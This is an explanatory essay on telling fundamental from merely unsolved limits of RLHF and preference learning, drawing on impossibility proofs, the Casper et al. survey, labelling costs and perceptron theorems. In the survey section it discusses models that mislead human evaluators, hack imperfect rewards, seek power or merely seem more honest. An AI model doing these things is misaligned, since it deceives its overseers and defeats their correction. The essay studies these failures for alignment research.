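# How to Tell Whether a Limitation of an Alignment Method Is Fundamental or Merely Unsolved

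## What it means to call a limitation fundamental

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Chatbot developers rely on it to turn a language model, which at first only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. RLHF is a form of preference learning, which includes any method that trains a model on people's judgements about which of its outputs are better. Preference learning is a central technique of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want, but it has persistent faults. For example, models trained this way can flatter their users or sound sure of themselves when they are wrong.

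Researchers disagree about which of these faults are fundamental, meaning roughly that no improvement to the method could remove them, and which are merely unsolved. If a fault is fundamental, effort should go into a different method or a second safeguard that catches what the first one misses, but giving up on a method over an unsolved fault may be a mistake. People support claims that a fault is fundamental with proofs, records of past failure, experiments and expert opinion, and it's hard to weigh this evidence before knowing exactly what the claim is.

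### How RLHF works

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as a combination of three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and training the AI system to score well on that model.

To collect feedback, developers ask people to judge the system's outputs. Most often a person sees one prompt, $x$, with two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and picks the better answer.

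The reward model turns a large pile of such choices into scores. It gives every answer a single number, $r(x,y)$, meant to predict human approval. Developers usually connect scores to choices through the Bradley-Terry model, which is the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

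Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win. A lead of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. In the notation of *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), this means maximising the average of $\log \sigma(r(y^+) - r(y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the answer a person chose and $y^-$ is the one they rejected.

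The last step trains the AI system itself. For this purpose the system is a policy, $\pi$: a rule giving the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ of each answer to each prompt. Training pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers and charges it for moving away from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

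The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is roughly accurate at best, and less accurate on answers unlike those that people judged. Without the penalty, as Casper and colleagues note, language models often learn to produce nonsense.

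This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation, which the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives in full, is short. Define a new policy

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms turns the objective into $-\beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last part doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence can't go below zero, and it reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. In words: the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$.

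Suppose the starting model gives a dull answer 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 2. With $\beta = 1$ the good answer rises to about 45%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to about 86%. An answer with an old probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward, which is already a small impossibility result. (Real training only approximates this solution, since nobody can add up $Z(x)$ over every possible answer.)

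The same formula also shows that whether a limitation counts as fundamental can depend on how the method is defined. Solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels $Z(x)$, because both answers share a prompt, and leaves an expression for people's choices in terms of the policy alone. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this expression to train the policy directly on the choices, with no separate reward model, which also saves memory and computation, as *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) notes. By the three-step definition this is no longer RLHF, even though it uses the same comparisons, Bradley-Terry assumption and KL penalty. So a fault that comes from fitting a separate reward model could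 be "fundamental to RLHF" and still disappear with a modest change of algorithm, while a fault that comes from relying on comparisons would remain.

### The four parts of a claim of impossibility

A claim that something is impossible is incomplete until it specifies four things: the set of methods it covers, the task, the standard of success (perfect or just good enough), and the resources allowed, such as data, computing power or hours of human attention. Changing any of these can turn "impossible" into "possible", even if the original proof is correct.

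Sorting is a good worked example because the proof takes a few lines. The claim is that four comparisons are too few to sort four items. The method class is every procedure that learns about the items only by checking which of two comes first. The task is to sort any four distinct items, whatever their starting order. The standard is to be right every time, and the resources are four comparisons.

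Four items can arrive in $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ orders. Each comparison has two possible answers, so four comparisons have at most $2^4 = 16$ patterns of answers. If two orders produce the same pattern, a procedure must do the same thing for both, so it can be right for at most 16 of the 24 orders. Every procedure limited to four comparisons therefore fails on at least eight of them. Unlike a record of failed attempts, this proof also covers procedures that nobody has thought of yet.

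Changing any of the parts changes the result. A fifth comparison allows 32 patterns, which is enough. One procedure that sorts the items in five comparisons compares the first item with the second, the third with the fourth, and then the smaller items of the two pairs, after which it needs at most two more. If we keep the limit of four but lower the standard, the same procedure, stopped after four comparisons and guessing where it has to, gets two-thirds of random orders right. If we change the task so that the items arrive as two pairs, each already in order, only six orders remain and three comparisons are enough.

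Changing the method class has the largest effect. For example, the numbers 42, 17, 45 and 12 can be sorted without comparing any two of them. Putting them in piles by last digit and collecting the piles in order gives 42, 12, 45, 17. Doing the same by first digit, while keeping the order within each pile, gives 12, 17, 42, 45. Each placement has ten possible outcomes where a comparison has two, so the counting argument doesn't apply. Sorting a thousand items by comparison takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case, while sorting by digits takes one pass through the list per digit. The theorem about comparisons still holds, but it is no longer an obstacle for anyone sorting numbers.

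Sorting by digits works only if the items have digits, so someone with a balance scale and a heap of unmarked weights can't use it, even if they know it is the better class of method. Preference learning may or may not have the same problem. If people can reliably say how much better one answer is than another (cardinal feedback), then a limit on learning from choices alone (ordinal feedback) is easy to escape. Otherwise, that escape is possible only in theory. Theorems about comparisons can't settle whether people are able to give such feedback.

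Outside sorting, a well-known change of task concerns the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. But programmers need answers only about their own programs, and the blog post *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible* (2009) observes that the question is often easy for most programs people write. For instance, a program whose only loops run a fixed number of times must stop. A Microsoft project called TERMINATOR also had good success at finding programs that could hang.

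Engineers routinely make the corresponding change to the standard. Another post, *Impossibility Proofs*, quotes a passage on why system developers keep working on a problem after someone has proved it impossible. According to the passage, stubbornness is one explanation, but a better one is that developers have some flexibility in their goals and can settle for less than absolute success.

### Four meanings of "fundamental", and "unsolved"

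With the four parts in view, the word "fundamental" turns out to cover at least four different claims.

In the narrowest sense, a limitation is fundamental if no method in the class can overcome it. Sorting with four comparisons is one example. Another is the perceptron, an early one-layer neural network, which cannot represent some simple functions that networks with more layers can. Casper and colleagues use the word in roughly this way, to mean that overcoming the problem would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. The remedy is to use a method outside the class, which may be easy or infeasible.

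A broader claim is that no method using this data can do it, however clever. Bradley-Terry supplies a tiny example. Because only differences between scores matter, adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves every predicted choice exactly as it was. No algorithm can work out from choices alone whether the 5 is there, and a billion more choices wouldn't help. Only data of another kind could. (This particular gap is harmless, since the added 5 cancels out of the ideal policy as well. A limitation can be fundamental and not matter.)

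The broadest claim is that no method can do the task, as with the general halting problem. In that case, neither a new algorithm nor new data will help, and researchers can only change the task or the standard.

Sometimes people mean instead that overcoming the limitation is possible but would take impractical amounts of resources. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, give the example of imitating certain deep neural networks with shallow ones, which is possible in principle, but the number of parameters the shallow network needs can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Claims of this kind most need a date, because the resources available change. If a method needs ten times more human labour than anyone will pay for today, a cheaper source of judgements could remove the obstacle, but a requirement that grows exponentially is much harder to meet.

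The first three claims differ in strength. If no method can do a task, then no method using comparisons can, and RLHF can't either. The reverse inference is invalid, and much of the confusion about limits probably comes from making it, as when people repeat a result proved for one class of methods as if it applied to alignment in general.

Calling a limitation "unsolved" means that nobody knows a fix and nobody has ruled one out. In the sorting example, the counting argument shows that 28 comparisons are too few for twelve items, but it does not rule out 29. Someone who knew only that argument, and knew of no procedure that managed with 29, would have had to call the question open. Failed searches for such a procedure would have been some evidence that none existed, and stronger evidence the harder people had looked. The true minimum turned out to be 30. So calling a problem unsolved does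 not imply that more effort would solve it, because it may later prove to be impossible.

### How people have read impossibility theorems

Physicists have misjudged several impossibility theorems. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that hidden variables, extra facts beneath the quantum description, could not complete quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that one of its assumptions already contained the conclusion. Physicists still described the proof as decisive in 1963, three years before John Bell showed that the formal result didn't support the informal claim. *No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021) opens with this history, then asks what an impossibility theorem can establish.

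Dardashti's main case comes from particle physics. In the 1960s physicists hoped to merge two kinds of symmetry: those of space and time, and "internal" ones such as exchanging a proton for a neutron. Attempts failed, and a series of theorems seemed to explain why. In the last of them, in 1967, Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula listed five conditions and proved that under these conditions the two kinds of symmetry cannot mix. Work on the idea largely stopped. Then between 1971 and 1974 three groups, all working on other problems, mixed the two kinds and arrived at supersymmetry. They met all five conditions but dropped a premise that wasn't on the list, that a structure called a Lie algebra describes the symmetries. They used a more general structure, the graded Lie algebra, which mathematicians had introduced in the mid-1950s.

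Dardashti builds a general account from cases like this. A no-go result is a contradiction between a goal, sometimes combined with background assumptions about the world, and a set of physical assumptions, the mathematical structure that represents them, and the framework in which the proof takes place. At least one of these has to be given up, but logic doesn't determine which. Physicists have tended to give up the goal, since it was the one element not yet part of established physics. Dardashti thinks this is usually premature, and that such theorems are "(at first) best understood as go theorems", meaning guides to what to try next. If the replacements for a premise lead to new contradictions or absurd consequences, confidence in the impossibility rises. On this account, the strength of an impossibility claim depends partly on how hard people have tried to get around it.

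The goal also needs scrutiny. Cuffaro (2016), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that some quantum theorems are striking as results about what the world is like but have no force on the question of what a classical machine could be built to reproduce. As Dardashti explains, proving that a strong goal is impossible does not prove that a weaker goal it implies is also impossible. A proof that a method cannot be perfect therefore does not by itself show that it cannot be good enough.

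The account also applies well to preference learning, where the mathematical structure is again the easiest premise to overlook. A proof that no reward model can serve people who disagree may depend on the premise that the model gives each answer one number, which looks like a convenience of notation.

Every theorem has premises that someone can deny, but Dardashti's account alone doesn't distinguish a denial that is easy to act on (use the digits) from a useless one (wish that the weights had digits). It also doesn't explicitly consider resources. Dardashti adds a historical argument, listing other no-go theorems that physicists later got round, such as a 1981 proof about simulating neutrinos on a lattice, which they got round in 1992 by adding an extra dimension. But these examples were chosen because the theorems fell. Without a count of the theorems that stood, they provide little evidence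 about whether a new one will fall.

Brcic and Yampolskiy take another approach and sort theorems by how the impossibility arises. They list more than forty results that bear on AI, under five types:

- Deduction: limits on proof and computation, such as the halting problem.
- Indistinguishability: different causes produce the same data, so no amount of data can tell them apart.
- Induction: too many explanations fit a finite body of experience.
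- Tradeoffs: several desirable properties cannot all hold at once.
- Intractability: a solution exists in principle, but the resources to reach it don't.

Three of these correspond fairly well to the meanings above. Indistinguishability is the claim about data, intractability is the claim about resources, and deduction mostly yields claims about every method. Their table also records whether anyone has proved each result, which is useful because a result's reputation is a poor guide to whether it has been proved. Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, is listed as unproven. A theorem on the uncontrollability of AI is listed as proven only "under degenerate conditions", and the authors remark that the same proof would show that people cannot control themselves. The proof therefore probably uses a notion of control too strict to be of interest.

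Their most important conclusion is that the worst results for AI safety, which are deductive, rule out a 100% guarantee but leave probabilistic guarantees attainable. They leave open how high a probability is enough. Readers can learn from a theorem's type how the proof works, but not whether its premises hold for real people and real models, or how far current practice is from the limit. The no free lunch theorems show how much these omissions can matter. Averaged evenly over every possible problem, all learning algorithms do equally well, so none beats guessing. Machine learning still works because the problems people care about have structure and are nothing like an even sample.

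A third reading, the most optimistic, comes from Guo's (2026) University of Hong Kong doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, which treats impossibility results as design specifications. A result qualifies only if designers can compute the boundary from observable properties of the system, crossing it provably reduces performance by a quantified amount, and respecting it yields a rule about what to build. Guo's example is the sorting bound, which designers can use to decide when to switch to sorting by digits. One of the thesis's sixteen results concerns preference learning. Once people's choices depart from the Bradley-Terry model by more than a threshold, the amount of data needed jumps from order $n \log n$ to order $n^2$, where $n$ is the size of the problem. The resulting rule is to test the Bradley-Terry assumption first and change method if it fails.

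This reading sets a stricter standard for a theorem than the others do, and a result that meets all three conditions is more useful than one that only shows something is impossible. But the rule usually comes from outside the theorem. The count of 24 orders and 16 patterns doesn't lead to the idea of sorting by digits, which Herman Hollerith was already doing with tabulating machines in 1887. Many important theorems also fail the test. Guo cites Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem, that no method of combining voters' rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, as an earlier example of the pattern, but that theorem doesn't quantify what is lost by dropping a condition.

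The larger risk is that people will overlook a specification's premises. Guo's central result is a ceiling on how many steps a language model can reason through reliably, measured at 19 to 31 steps across twelve transformer models. The abstract says that no amount of training moves this ceiling, but the first chapter adds that the proof holds for a fixed architecture and under a "sparse-task hypothesis" about the reasoning involved. An engineer who uses the number without checking the hypothesis has a precise rule that may not apply. The preference-learning rule has a similar weakness, because its boundary depends on how far people's choices depart from Bradley-Terry. An engineer has to estimate that departure from people's choices because the system's design doesn't reveal it.

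## Expert judgement: the survey that sorted RLHF's problems

The most thorough attempt to separate RLHF's fundamental problems from its unsolved ones relies on expert judgement. In their 2023 survey Casper and colleagues, a group of 32 researchers, list 23 problems and give a verdict on each. They call thirteen "tractable", meaning that better methodology could address them within RLHF, and ten "fundamental", in the sense that only a method outside RLHF could overcome them. Their advice is that developers should either avoid the fundamental problems by not using RLHF or compensate for them with other safety measures. (One sentence in the paper says that RLHF "could" fully address these problems, an evident slip for "could not".)

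The tractable group includes biased, careless or malicious evaluators, policies that attackers can exploit, and the loss of variety in a model's answers after training. The table lists the ten fundamental problems, with the reasons from the survey's Appendix B.

| Problem | Reason for calling it fundamental | Authors' own qualification |
|---|---|---|
| People can't evaluate performance on difficult tasks well | Human intelligence is limited, so people can't be expected to judge superhuman models on complex tasks | |
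| People can be misled, so a model can game their evaluations | Nobody can fully overcome human fallibility, especially when training pushes the policy to exploit it | |
| Collecting feedback involves a trade-off between cost and quality | Diverse, high-quality examples, such as long conversations, take more effort | |
| Feedback involves a trade-off between richness and efficiency | Richer annotations take more effort | |
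| One person's values are hard to represent with a reward function | Nobody can model context perfectly, and a reward function may be the wrong way to describe what people want | Marginal: better modelling helps |
| One reward function can't represent a diverse society | "Trivial" | A limit of alignment itself, not of RLHF |
| Reward models can generalise badly even from correct labels | A finite sample can't perfectly represent an unlimited range of cases, and real use always differs from training | Marginal: better sampling helps |
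| Optimising an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | While the reward model is imperfect, reward hacking remains possible | |
| Policies can do badly in real use even if every reward in training was correct | The same as for reward models | Marginal: better sampling helps |
| Optimal reinforcement-learning agents tend to seek power | Power is useful to agents | |

Most of the reasons take only a sentence or two. The paper also reports no votes or individual ratings, so readers can't tell which verdicts its 32 authors disagreed about.

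### Is the sorting consistent?

Casper and colleagues call their distinction "soft" and mark five verdicts as marginal. Three are in the table, and the other two are careless human mistakes and exploitable policies, which they class as tractable. Two of the five show why these cases are hard to place, because they get opposite verdicts even though both problems can be reduced but not eliminated. Human mistakes are classed as tractable because better working conditions and quality checks can address them, though never fully. Better sampling can also address bad generalisation by reward models, but that problem is classed as fundamental because no finite sample is perfect.

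The survey lacks a fixed standard of success, and neither of two possible standards produces its published list of ten fundamental problems. If "fundamental" means that RLHF can't remove a problem completely, human mistakes and exploitable policies also belong on the list, bringing it to at least twelve. If it means that better practice within RLHF can't do much about the problem, the three marginal entries in the table drop out, leaving at most seven.

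Treating mistakes as tractable and people's susceptibility to being misled as fundamental is partly defensible, because independent mistakes average out. If each evaluator picks the better answer 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven 92%. Averaging doesn't help when a policy has learned to produce answers that fool nearly everyone in the same way, so the optimisation pressure that the survey mentions does make a difference. But the survey also includes common misconceptions and shared biases among the tractable mistakes, and those don't average out either.

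Another difficulty is that several of the ten problems have little to do with RLHF. The authors say this about the problem of representing a diverse society. Their explanation of power-seeking doesn't mention human feedback, and any trained policy can fail in conditions it wasn't trained for. Any method that pays people for information also has to trade cost against quality. These problems meet the criterion only technically, because overcoming them would take something other than RLHF, but dropping RLHF wouldn't overcome them. So the advice to avoid a fundamental problem by using another method doesn't work here.

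By my count, that leaves five problems that come from RLHF's own components. Two come from relying on human judges (difficult tasks and misleading answers) and three from relying on a learned reward (one person's values, bad generalisation and reward hacking).

### Where RLHF ends

Whether even these five are fundamental depends on what counts as RLHF. Suppose an AI critic points out errors in two answers before a person chooses between them. This is still RLHF by the survey's three-step definition, because a person gives the feedback, a reward model imitates it, and the policy trains on that model. If critics let people judge difficult tasks reliably, the first problem in the table would prove to have been merely unsolved. But according to Appendix B, solving it would mean no longer using human feedback "in the way that RLHF does", which could be read as excluding assisted judgement too.

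AI feedback is harder to classify. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a language model picks which of two answers better fits a principle from a written list, and those choices train the reward model. Strictly, this falls outside the 2023 definition, because the reward model no longer imitates people's evaluations. But Casper and colleagues also say that AI feedback depends fundamentally on humans, who produced the judging model's training data and control its prompts.

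More recent usage defines RLHF differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which Nathan Lambert last revised in November 2026, lists Constitutional AI among the uses of RLHF and treats AI-generated choices as a cheaper input to the same process. It puts reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in a separate stage of training, where a program gives the reward, for instance by checking a mathematical answer or running tests on code. One chapter distinguishes Direct Preference Optimization, which has no reward model, from RLHF, but another cites models trained that way as evidence of what RLHF can do.

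Some newer methods make it less clear even what counts as an automatic check. With rubrics, a language model writes a list of criteria for each prompt, and an AI judge scores answers against the list. For a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit, one criterion is that the answer contains exactly five, which a program could check, and another is that the language stimulates curiosity, which is a matter of taste. Humans may contribute only the instructions for writing the rubrics.

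Moving outside RLHF removes some of its problems but not others. When a program checks the answer, it no longer matters whether a person could judge it or be fooled by it. The model can still hack the reward, since code can pass its tests and be wrong, and it can still seek power or fail in unfamiliar conditions. Automatic checks also exist only for some tasks, since no program can verify, for example, that advice was tactful.

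AI judges widen the range of tasks that can be evaluated, but Casper and colleagues object that somebody must first make sure the judge is aligned, which is the original problem. AI judges also have their own faults, such as a tendency to prefer their own answers. A claim like "unaided people cannot judge this task" is much easier to test than "this is fundamental to RLHF", because it names the component at fault and doesn't depend on how RLHF is defined.

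### The two cost trade-offs

Developers with a fixed budget face a trade-off between cost and quality, because they can buy many quick judgements or fewer careful ones. Casper and colleagues give the example of long conversations, which take longer to judge. Including them leaves less money for other examples, but without them the model gets little training on how to behave in long conversations. Developers can get more from a budget by choosing examples that are varied or that the reward model is unsure about, although a model's estimate of its own uncertainty can be unreliable. They can also use free feedback from users, but it may be biased or deliberately poisoned.

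Prices have changed this trade-off a great deal. According to Lambert's book, one human preference label in 2026 costs about \$1 or more, sometimes above \$10, while one AI label costs less than \$0.01. A \$500,000 contract, which Lambert calls a smaller one, would buy 500,000 human labels at \$1 each, 50,000 at \$10, or more than 50 million AI labels. The gap is likely to grow, since human labour costs stay roughly constant while AI gets cheaper for the same performance.

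Cheap AI labels don't remove the trade-off, because their errors differ from those in human labels. The book's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the share of users who prefer short answers, and the true figure is 60%. With 100 human votes at \$1 each, the typical error is about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 votes it is about half a point. An AI judge slightly biased toward long answers might put the share at 55%, and it would still be 5 points off after a million labels. So the AI judge is the better choice for budgets below about \$100, and human votes are better above that. A reward model has to learn thousands of such preferences at once, so in practice it takes a far larger budget before human labels become the better choice.

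One compromise is to send the difficult cases to people and the rest to an AI. If people judge a tenth of 100,000 comparisons at \$5 each, the total is about \$51,000, compared with \$500,000 if they judge them all. In studies the book cites, such mixtures worked best on broader sets of tasks. Leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the book predicts that AI feedback will never replace it completely.

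The trade-off is real, but it is "fundamental" only in the sense that resources are limited. Better feedback costs more, though the price of a given quality has fallen sharply for some kinds of feedback since 2023. The trade-off doesn't show that any particular level of quality is out of reach.

The trade-off between richness and efficiency concerns what each label contains. Choosing between two answers is quick, but the choice doesn't record how much better the chosen answer is. In an example from Casper and colleagues, option A is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Option B is worth 10 in 40% of cases, and in the other 60% the evaluator overlooks its value and counts it as 0. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model scores it higher by $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. But B is worth more on average, 4 compared with 1, even when the overlooked cases count as 0.

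Numerical ratings would get this case right. However, they take more thought than choices, people use the scale inconsistently, and the order in which they see the answers affects their scores. Other formats have their own costs:

- Sliders record the strength of a preference, but developers then need a more complicated model of how each person uses the slider.
- Category labels are easy to give, but the right category may be missing from the list.
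- Corrections to an answer take effort, and their quality depends on the evaluator's skill.
- Written comments carry the most information, but they are hard to turn into a reward.

All of this supports the survey's reason, that richer annotations require more effort. But that is a claim about effort per label, and a developer needs useful information per hour. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, while a choice among eight levels carries up to three. If people used the eight levels consistently and took less than three times as long, the richer format could be more efficient. Whether they do needs to be tested, and the answer may differ between tasks.

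Current practice suggests that cost isn't the only obstacle. Lambert's book describes early work at Anthropic in which evaluators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each mark to a simple choice for training the reward model, even though they had already paid for the richer feedback. Perhaps the standard training method had no good way to use the extra detail, which would be easy to fix, or perhaps the detail was too unreliable to help, which would not be easy to fix.

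### How much expert judgement of difficulty is worth

Calling a problem fundamental is partly a forecast that nobody will solve it by improving RLHF. Experts' recent forecasts about AI have a poor record. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

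The largest misses were in mathematics. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

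In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a forecasting study, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. That averages 4 percentage points a year over 15 years, so a solution in 2026 would be very early but wouldn't strictly contradict the forecast. The experts also disagreed widely, and differences between them accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. This is a reason to be careful with the verdict of any single group, including the RLHF survey's 32 authors.

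I think this is at most weak evidence that experts exaggerate difficulty in general and that some of the ten "fundamental" problems will soon be solved.

The misses weren't independent. Todd traces many of his to a single uncertainty, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Not everything moved faster than forecast, since most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

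More importantly, the forecasts Todd checked covered capabilities, revenue, use and the wider economy, where outcomes are fairly easy to observe. Alignment has no equivalent of a FrontierMath score. Casper and colleagues point out that RLHF optimises for human approval, so its failures tend to be ones that people struggle to notice. If approval ratings rise, the model may have become more honest or better at seeming honest, and a forecaster who predicted either could claim to be right.

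The questions also differ in form. Researchers who guessed 2054 were wrong about a date, but they never called the task impossible. Calling a problem "fundamental" means that no version of the method could solve it, and mistakes about dates are weak evidence about whether experts can judge that. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) raises a related problem with AI forecasting systems. These now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but researchers don't yet know how far that success extends to conditional questions, such as how the result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Whether a better version of RLHF would solve a given problem is also a conditional question.

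The record on capabilities matters most when the obstacle is that models aren't capable enough or cost too much. In 2023, Casper and colleagues were unsure how far AI feedback could safely supplement human feedback. By 2026, AI feedback was a routine part of training, largely because models had become better and cheaper judges, although its safety is still in question. The same record has mixed implications for the claim that people can't evaluate superhuman work, because faster progress means better AI critics but also means that models will outmatch their human evaluators sooner than the experts expected.

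## Proofs about what a model can represent: the perceptron

Experts can misjudge how hard a problem is, but a correct proof stays correct however much models improve. One kind of proof concerns whether a model can represent a given function, meaning that some setting of the model's adjustable numbers would make it compute that function. If no setting would, more data and better training can't help.

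The best-known examples in AI concern the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved that certain kinds of perceptron cannot do some tasks that sound easy. Many researchers took this to mean that neural networks in general were a dead end. The theorems still hold, but that conclusion was wrong, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

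### A weighted vote of simple detectors

A perceptron decides whether a picture has some property. The picture, $X$, is a grid of points, each black or white. A set of detectors, $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$, each read some of the points and output 1 or 0. The perceptron multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold:

$$\psi(X) = 1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \sum_i \alpha_i \, \varphi_i(X) > \theta$$

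Training changes the weights $\alpha_i$ and the threshold $\theta$ but not the detectors. Olazaran (1991) reports in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that Rosenblatt's Mark I machine had a 20 by 20 grid and 512 detectors, each of which could read up to 40 of the 400 points. Rosenblatt had shown that if some choice of weights does a task, then training will find one after a finite number of corrections. This result did not establish which tasks have such weights.

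If the detectors had no limits, a single one could compute the whole answer, and there would be no limitation to prove. So Minsky and Papert limited how much each detector can read. At first they limited the diameter of the area it covers, but as *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* recounts, they soon found it more interesting to limit the number of points. A perceptron's order is the largest number of points that any of its detectors reads.

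Some properties, such as convexity, need only a low order. A shape is not convex exactly when some point between two of its points lies outside it. Detectors that each check three points are therefore enough to test for convexity, however large the picture.

### XOR and parity

The smallest failure involves two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and detectors that read one input each. The task is exclusive-or (XOR): answer yes if exactly one input is 1. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the four cases require:

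$$
\begin{aligned}
(0,0) \to \text{no:} \quad & 0 \le \theta \\
(1,0) \to \text{yes:} \quad & w_1 > \theta \\
(0,1) \to \text{yes:} \quad & w_2 > \theta \\
(1,1) \to \text{no:} \quad & w_1 + w_2 \le \theta
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the second and third lines gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. By the first line, $2\theta$ is at least as large as $\theta$, so $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$. This contradicts the fourth line, so no weights work.

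Suppose we add one more detector, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and give it a weight of $-2$. Then $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2 > 0.5$ holds exactly when one input is 1 and the other is 0. So a perceptron can compute XOR at order 2 but not at order 1.

Parity extends XOR to $n$ inputs, asking whether the number of 1s is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that the order has to be $n$, meaning that at least one detector must read every input. The proof supposes that a perceptron of order $k$ computes parity, and then shows that $k$ can't be less than $n$:

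1. Rewrite the detectors as masks. A mask outputs 1 when every input in some set is 1. For example, the detector "$x_1$ is on and $x_2$ is off" equals $x_1 - x_1x_2$, which is one mask minus another. Any detector that reads $k$ inputs breaks down in this way into masks on at most $k$ inputs.
2. Average over rearrangements. Shuffling the inputs doesn't change how many of them are 1, so the perceptron must still be right after any shuffle. If its total is above the threshold for every shuffle, then the average total is above it too, and the same goes for totals at or below the threshold. So the averaged perceptron also computes parity, and in it all masks of size $j$ share a single weight, $\beta_j$.
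3. Count the active masks. When $m$ inputs are on, $\binom{m}{j}$ masks of size $j$ output 1. The total is therefore $p(m) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \beta_j \binom{m}{j}$, a polynomial in $m$ of degree at most $k$.
4. Count the crossings. The total must be low at $m=0$, high at $m=1$, low at $m=2$, and so on up to $m=n$, so it crosses the threshold $n$ times. (Raising the threshold very slightly rules out cases where the curve only touches it.) A polynomial of degree $k$ can cross a level at most $k$ times, so $k \ge n$.

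Even when the order is high enough, the weights can be impractically large. The simplest solution for parity with masks gives masks of one, two, three and four inputs weights of 1, $-2$, 4 and $-8$, and so on, reaching a magnitude of 524,288 at twenty inputs. Minsky and Papert warned that no simple analogue device could store the range of weights that some properties require on grids of more than about twenty points.

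### Connectedness

Minsky and Papert probably cared most about their result on connectedness, which is whether a figure is all in one piece. For detectors of limited diameter, the proof needs only four pictures. Each has three long horizontal bars, with a short vertical stroke at each end that joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both strokes go up, the bottom bar is separate, and if both go down, the top bar is. If one goes up and the other down, the figure is connected.

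When both strokes are up, the figure is disconnected, so the total must be at or below the threshold. Moving either stroke down on its own connects the figure, so each change must raise the total above the threshold. No detector is wide enough to cover both ends, so moving both strokes down raises the total by the sum of the two increases, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the disconnected figure as connected. This is the XOR contradiction again, with the two ends of the picture as the inputs.

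This proof doesn't cover detectors of limited order, which can read points that are far apart. But Minsky and Papert showed that the order needed for connectedness grows with the size of the grid. On a 100 by 100 grid with opposite edges joined, some detectors must read many hundreds of points. A simple computer program can do the task by marking one black point, then its black neighbours, then theirs, and so on, and checking whether any black points are left unmarked. Minsky and Papert were surprised to find that a computer working one step at a time needs very little memory for the task.

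Changing the task removes the limit here too. Minsky and Papert (1972) note in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* that when figures have no holes, adding up how sharply the outline turns at every point gives 360 degrees per object. Each turn is a local measurement, so a sum of local measurements can count the objects. This method fails only because real pictures may contain holes, and checking for holes is as hard as the original problem.

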